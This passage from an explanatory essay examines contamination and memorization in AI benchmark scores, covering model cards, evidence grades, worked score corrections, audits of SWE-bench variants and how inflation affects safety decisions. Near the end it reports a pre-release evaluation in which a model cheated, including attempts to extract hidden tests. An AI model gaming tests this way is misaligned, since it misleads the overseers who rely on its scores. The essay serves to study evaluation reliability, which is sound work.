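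Token use deserves more attention as a possible sign of exposure. Mythos Preview used an average of 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 1.11 million for the best Opus 4.6 run, which scored 83.7%. Getting slightly more answers right with about a fifth of the tokens could reflect more skilful searching, but a model that already knew some of the answers and only had to confirm them would be expected to show the same pattern.

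Anthropic could check why the model used fewer tokens by comparing the savings on questions it answered without tools with the savings on the rest. If most of the savings came from the first group, prior knowledge would be a likely explanation. Similar savings in both groups would point to better searching.

The April card has no comparable estimate for Terminal-Bench or for OSWorld, where a model uses a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A model that goes straight to the right menu or command in either benchmark may just know the software, so evidence of memorized test solutions would be particularly useful.

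### What changed in later system cards

Anthropic published its next card for a Mythos model in June 2026, covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. For memorization, Anthropic refers readers to the screen in the April card, which tested Mythos Preview and so could not have examined the new model's patches. Anthropic described SWE-bench Pro more carefully in June, as having "reduced" leakage, than in April, when it described the benchmark as having "no public ground-truth leakage".

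The June card also includes scores on public and held-out versions of the Legal Agent Benchmark. Harvey, a legal software company, keeps the held-out tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the only model with a score on both, got 9.6 on the public set and 10.4 on the held-out one. If the two sets are equally difficult, these scores give no sign that the public score is inflated. Fable 5 scored 13.3 on the held-out set and Mythos 5 scored 16.9 on the public one, but their different safeguards make that gap hard to interpret.

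When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it no longer reported results for SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp or CharXiv. It still reported results for SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual but didn't describe a memorization screen for either.

It also added DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE and 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The difference of nearly 14 points does not measure how much contamination inflated the SWE-bench Pro score, because the tasks differ in difficulty and many of DeepSWE's hidden tests accept only one particular solution. Anthropic found valid solutions that failed these tests.

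Benchmarks built from new problems can also be contaminated. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on a research mathematics benchmark with problems from papers posted in June 2026, the same month as the model's knowledge cutoff. It states that it did not check for overlap and that contamination "cannot be ruled out". For the June card, it had chosen earlier releases of the same benchmark to avoid contamination.

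### The developer's interest in the result

A company has an interest in finding that its new model's scores are genuine. In the SWE-bench case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, the reference cutoff and the auditor, which was itself a Claude model. Readers have to trust choices they can't test, although this doesn't mean the result is wrong. Outsiders couldn't easily repeat the analysis because Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners.

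Some of Anthropic's statements are more persuasive for the same reason. It had little to gain from revealing that most of CharXiv's question-and-answer pairs were in its training data, and nobody outside the company could have found out. The recalled helper functions, the caveat about hard problems and the missing MMMU-Pro score also suggest that Anthropic was not simply trying to present the model favourably. But its reassuring claim that memorization does not explain the improvement needs outside support.

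Results from other organisations can provide some independent evidence. Anthropic reports scores that Cursor measured on its own coding benchmark, which is based on real use of its editor. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2%, so Fable 5.1 led by 6.2 points on a test that its developer did not run. Its lead on SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark, was 16.6 points. Memorization might explain part of the larger lead, but so might differences in the tasks, the harnesses or the models' access to published fixes during the test.

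Anthropic could also publish the flagged problems with each model's patches and the auditor's scores. The gold patches are public, so other researchers could judge the similarities and see how the lead changes under their own rules. This would not require Anthropic to release any training data.

An outside evaluator given access by the developer could go further. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), a research group that tests advanced models, assessed how well it could carry out AI research, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR was not paid to write its summary of the assessment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. To check for contamination, an evaluator would need to choose the search terms and see the raw matches, and should be free to publish the results without the developer's edits.

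## How suspected contamination should change what is reported

Evaluators who suspect contamination often can't prove how much it raised a score. Anthropic withheld its MMMU-Pro score for this reason. Publishing the score and describing the evidence of contamination is usually more useful, because readers then know which conclusions they can still draw.

### Four grades of evidence

Readers use a score to judge how much of this kind of work a model can do, how it ranks against other models, and how well it handles new tasks. Contamination may undermine one of these judgments without affecting another.

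If nobody has checked for contamination, the evaluator should say so in the report. Otherwise, readers may assume that a check found nothing. An evaluator who checked and found nothing should describe the method, because some probes miss almost every item a model was trained on.

"Signs of exposure" is the right wording when the evidence has another plausible explanation. For example: "In two of the 54 games, the model used a hidden fact before observing it. We have not ruled out a guess or a leak during the test." *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) follows a similar rule. Its auditors ran 40 web searches for 20 software-repair tasks to see whether the tasks and their solutions appeared in the top ten results. They treated each hit only as a lead until one of them had checked the original source, the benchmark version and how the material could leak, and they recorded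 "unknown" where evidence was missing. Even a confirmed hit shows only that a developer could have collected the solution.

"Exposure shown" requires a match in the training data, or behaviour with no other reasonable explanation. The evaluator might write: "The model was trained on solutions to at least two of the games. We do not know how much this raised its score." The second sentence is necessary because many readers will otherwise assume the score is worthless.

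To report "inflation estimated", the evaluator needs a comparison, such as the one with altered tasks. The report could then read, "Exposure raised the score by an estimated 22 points (95% interval: 3 to 41)." The evaluator should also name the comparison models, since the estimate depends on them.

| Evidence | Level | Rank | Skill on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check made | Describes these tasks only | Provisional | Needs held-out results |
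| Signs of exposure | Give scores with and without the suspect tasks | Stands only if the order is the same on both | Needs held-out results |
| Exposure shown | May be too high, by an unknown amount | Stands only if the other models had the same advantage | Needs held-out results |
| Inflation estimated | Give the corrected score and its interval | Stands if the corrected scores differ by more than the error | Supported if the estimate came from new tasks |

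In all four cases, it remains true that the model solved that many of those tasks under those conditions.

### Shared and unequal exposure

Suppose three models would score 60%, 50% and 40% on a benchmark without exposure to it. The answers to a fifth of the tasks leak to all three models, and each model solves all of those tasks. If the leaked tasks are of average difficulty, the scores become 68%, 60% and 52%. The ranking is still right, but the scores are 8 to 12 points too high. If the answers leak only to the weakest model, it scores 52% and overtakes the model with 50%, so both its score and the ranking are wrong.

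In a long interactive task, a leak can change the ranking even if all the models were exposed to it. The Infocom hint booklets changed the ranking of three models, which were within a point of each other without the booklets and up to 28 points apart with them.

Some rankings are unreliable even without contamination. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the two entries in any of the 29 pairs it tested at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Buyers who choose between those entries by rank are relying on noise.

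### A worked example

Suppose a model solves 62 of 100 tasks, including 18 of the 20 that the evaluator flags as possibly contaminated. If the evaluator excludes the flagged tasks, the model's score is 44 out of 80, or 55%. If the evaluator keeps them but counts every flagged success as a failure, the score is 44%. The report should give all three figures (62%, 55% and 44%) and explain what each assumes.

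The assumptions differ only in q, the share of the flagged tasks that the model would have solved without exposure:

score without exposure = 44 + 20q

The 62% figure holds if exposure made no difference, in which case q is 90%, the model's actual success rate on the flagged tasks. The 55% figure holds if, without exposure, the model would have done as well on the flagged tasks as on the rest. The 44% figure holds if it would have failed all 20 flagged tasks, which is unlikely for a model that solves more than half of the others.

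The flagged tasks may be easier or harder than the rest. If most of them are short bug fixes, a capable model might have solved 16 of the 20 without exposure. Its score would be 60%, and inflation would be only 2 points. If the flagged tasks are unusually hard, it might have solved only 4, which would put the score at 48% and inflation at 14 points. An evaluator can estimate q by running unexposed models of similar ability on the flagged tasks.

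The way tasks are flagged can also create a difference between the scores with and without them. An auditor who compares finished patches with the gold patch will mostly flag successes, since failed attempts seldom resemble it. Removing those tasks lowers the score even if every match is a coincidence, so the drop from 62% to 55% is not by itself evidence of inflation.

The 44% figure is not a guaranteed minimum either, because the evaluator may have missed some contaminated tasks. Chance also adds uncertainty, since with 80 tasks the 95% interval around 55% runs from about 44% to 66%.

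Now suppose a second model took the same test and solved 58 tasks, including 8 of the flagged ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 62% | 58% |
| The 80 unflagged tasks | 55% | 62.5% |
| Every flagged success discounted | 44% | 50% |

Model A leads on the full test, but model B leads by 7.5 points on the 80 unflagged tasks. The evaluator shouldn't rank either model above the other, since A's lead depends on the flagged tasks and B's could easily be chance.

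### What an interactive evaluation should publish

Readers can check an evaluator's judgement about contamination only if they can see what the model did and what it had been told. An interactive evaluation should publish:

- the full trajectories, including failed runs, so that others can find where each hidden fact first appeared;
- the steps used in each run, the step limit and, if possible, the number of steps that newcomers need;
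- the exact prompts, with any hints, lists of valid commands and tools that the harness supplied;
- the model's version, its training cutoff and the dates of the runs, because a company may change a model without changing its name;
- every probe for contamination, including those that found nothing, with the results on control tasks;
- results on held-out tasks, such as the newly written games that TALES recommends, beside the public score.

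Benchmark papers often omit even more basic information. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the original SWE-bench paper gave the number of tasks and a link to the data, but no clear release tag, grader version or rule for partial credit. If the grader changes later, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or more lenient grading.

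Publishing trajectories also creates a problem, because a successful run contains the solution. OpenAI advises benchmark authors to password-protect their data and developers to filter strictly for canary strings, unusual markers that authors add to a test so that developers can find and exclude it. For held-out tasks, an evaluator could show the trajectories to an outside reviewer and publish them only after retiring the tasks.

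### OpenAI's two withdrawals

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. Its audit found that some tests were faulty and that some models could recite gold patches.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed" to it in training. This implies that exposure inflated scores, but OpenAI published no estimate of how much of the six-point gain came from exposure. Its evidence meets the "exposure shown" grade above for some tasks. The faulty tests were sufficient reason to retire the benchmark, even without contamination.

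OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no case of a model reproducing a complete gold patch. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their review identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

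The audit was about faulty tasks, not contamination. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and some descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. Other tests were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them, so adding or subtracting 30% would not correct a score.

The figures do suggest looking for inside information in the best model's passes on broken tasks. That model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, failing only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the AI-assisted review judged to be broken. Weak tests account for about 30 of the 200, so at least 26 of its passes were on tasks where a correct solution could easily have failed. As with the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, these passes could reflect skilful guessing or inside information. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular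 AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The gap between a model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro does not measure contamination, because SWE-Bench Pro was designed to be harder and many of its tasks are broken. A model with no exposure to either benchmark would probably still score lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, and takes the gap as a sign of the scale of benchmark inflation.

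### Notes in launch posts

Companies now mention memorization when they release a model, but usually only in a footnote. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists SWE-Bench Pro scores of 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI adds in a footnote that labs have seen evidence of memorization on this test, but it does not identify the affected models or the number of tasks. Readers therefore can't tell whether Opus 4.7's lead of 5.7 points would remain after a correction. OpenAI had an incentive to question the comparison because its own model scored lower, but the doubt was justified.

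Anthropic's footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 is more informative. Anthropic reports that its screens flagged some problems in three SWE-bench tests, and that the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 holds when those problems are excluded. If the screens work, this supports only the claim that Opus 4.7 ranks above Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company. It does not support the 64.3% score as a measure of Opus 4.7's ability, or the model's lead over GPT-5.5. The footnote would be much more useful if it included the number of remaining problems and both models' scores on them.

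In a note to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor reports that it accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own code in the training data for the model, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's coding benchmark, though Cursor says the size of the effect is unclear. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the post and removed the data for future models.

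This is a good example of "exposure shown" with unknown inflation, and outsiders would have found the exposure very hard to discover. A caption on Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 listed CursorBench among the model's results without the warning, so someone who read only that page could have missed the problem. Cursor has since reported a score of 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1, a newer version of the test.

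Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor by the time Grok 4.5 came out. One company therefore controls both the benchmark and a model that competes on it. That company can compare the benchmark directly with its model's training data, but other developers have to trust a competitor's benchmark.

### Audit trails

A contamination warning is most useful when it stays attached to the score. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's developers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

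Ganhotra gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The director has no way of knowing that the model may have learned some of the tasks in training, or that the benchmark's publisher has abandoned it.

Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings on the two benchmarks without a label for each task. With labels for SWE-Bench Pro, anyone could have recalculated a model's score on the roughly 530 tasks that the AI-assisted review did not judge broken. OpenAI's two reviews disagreed about dozens of tasks, so the company would have needed to publish both sets of labels.

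Audits on this scale are expensive. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 separate reviews, and the engineers did not examine the other 445 tasks, where the filter may have missed faults. A small research group could not afford such an audit, but it could still publish its trajectories and state what it had not checked.

### Private benchmarks

A private benchmark is less likely to leak because its tasks and solutions are not on the public web, but outsiders can't check the tasks. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The post gives no results for other companies' models and, as Ganhotra points out, no information about how OpenAI chose or vetted the tasks. Readers can't tell whether the tests are fair, or whether OpenAI trained its models on similar problems.

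An independent company can hold the tasks instead. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark based on private code licensed from companies. Eight combinations of model and harness produced 640 scored runs, and the best combination solved 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so each combination attempted each task about eight times. As with repeated runs of one game, each combination's attempts could amount to only ten observations. The 95% interval around 38.8% would then extend about 30 points in each direction.

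Keeping a test private does not seem to stop it from becoming saturated, which happens when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and presented the results at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

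saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when that difference is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Public and private benchmarks did not differ meaningfully. In a model that combined all the factors, a benchmark's age and its number of test items had the most consistent effects.

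This is weak evidence about private tests, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The index also depends on how the researchers calculated the error. They used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. For a benchmark with 400 items and scores of 90% and 85%, this gives an index of about 0.8, whereas using the actual number of items would give about 0.01. The order of the benchmarks changed little under other settings, so the comparison between public and private tests is more reliable than the count of 29.

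Saturation is different from contamination. A private benchmark can saturate because the best models have mastered its tasks, in which case its high scores are genuine. So although the study shows that secrecy won't keep a benchmark useful forever, it doesn't show that private tests fail to prevent inflated scores. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's creators decide in advance when they will revise or retire it.

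The best arrangement is probably a private test that an outside reviewer can inspect. The reviewer could check that the tasks are fair and search the trajectories for leaks. The owner could publish old tasks as new ones replace them.

### Safety decisions

Companies also use capability scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI uses such results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). Outside groups rely on the same benchmarks. Before OpenAI's audit, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the Center for AI Safety would track the benchmark on its public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions".

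Inflation can make a company either too cautious or not cautious enough. Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model in the worked example could score 62%, 55% or 44% on those tasks, depending on how the company treats the flagged ones. The cautious choice is to use 62% and add the safeguards. Discounting every flagged success would lower the score to 44%, below the threshold, which could suit a company that wants to release the model quickly. A remembered attack may also be dangerous in itself, because a user could ask the model to repeat it.

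If the tasks instead measured how well the model detects dangerous code written by other models, 44% would be the cautious figure, because an inflated score would make the company trust a monitor that might miss new kinds of attack.

METR (2026) faced a similar choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, including attempts to extract a task's hidden tests. Its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and counted the cheating. Although cheating during a test differs from contamination, the evaluator should handle the score in the same way, by giving the result under each reasonable rule for counting cheating and stating which rule the safety decision used.

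A company can also avoid relying on any single benchmark. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the model's ability to do AI research partly from internal measures of whether AI had doubled the pace of its own development, and compared its conclusion with external test results. An inflated score on one public benchmark would affect this kind of decision much less than it would affect a decision based on whether a single score passes a fixed threshold.
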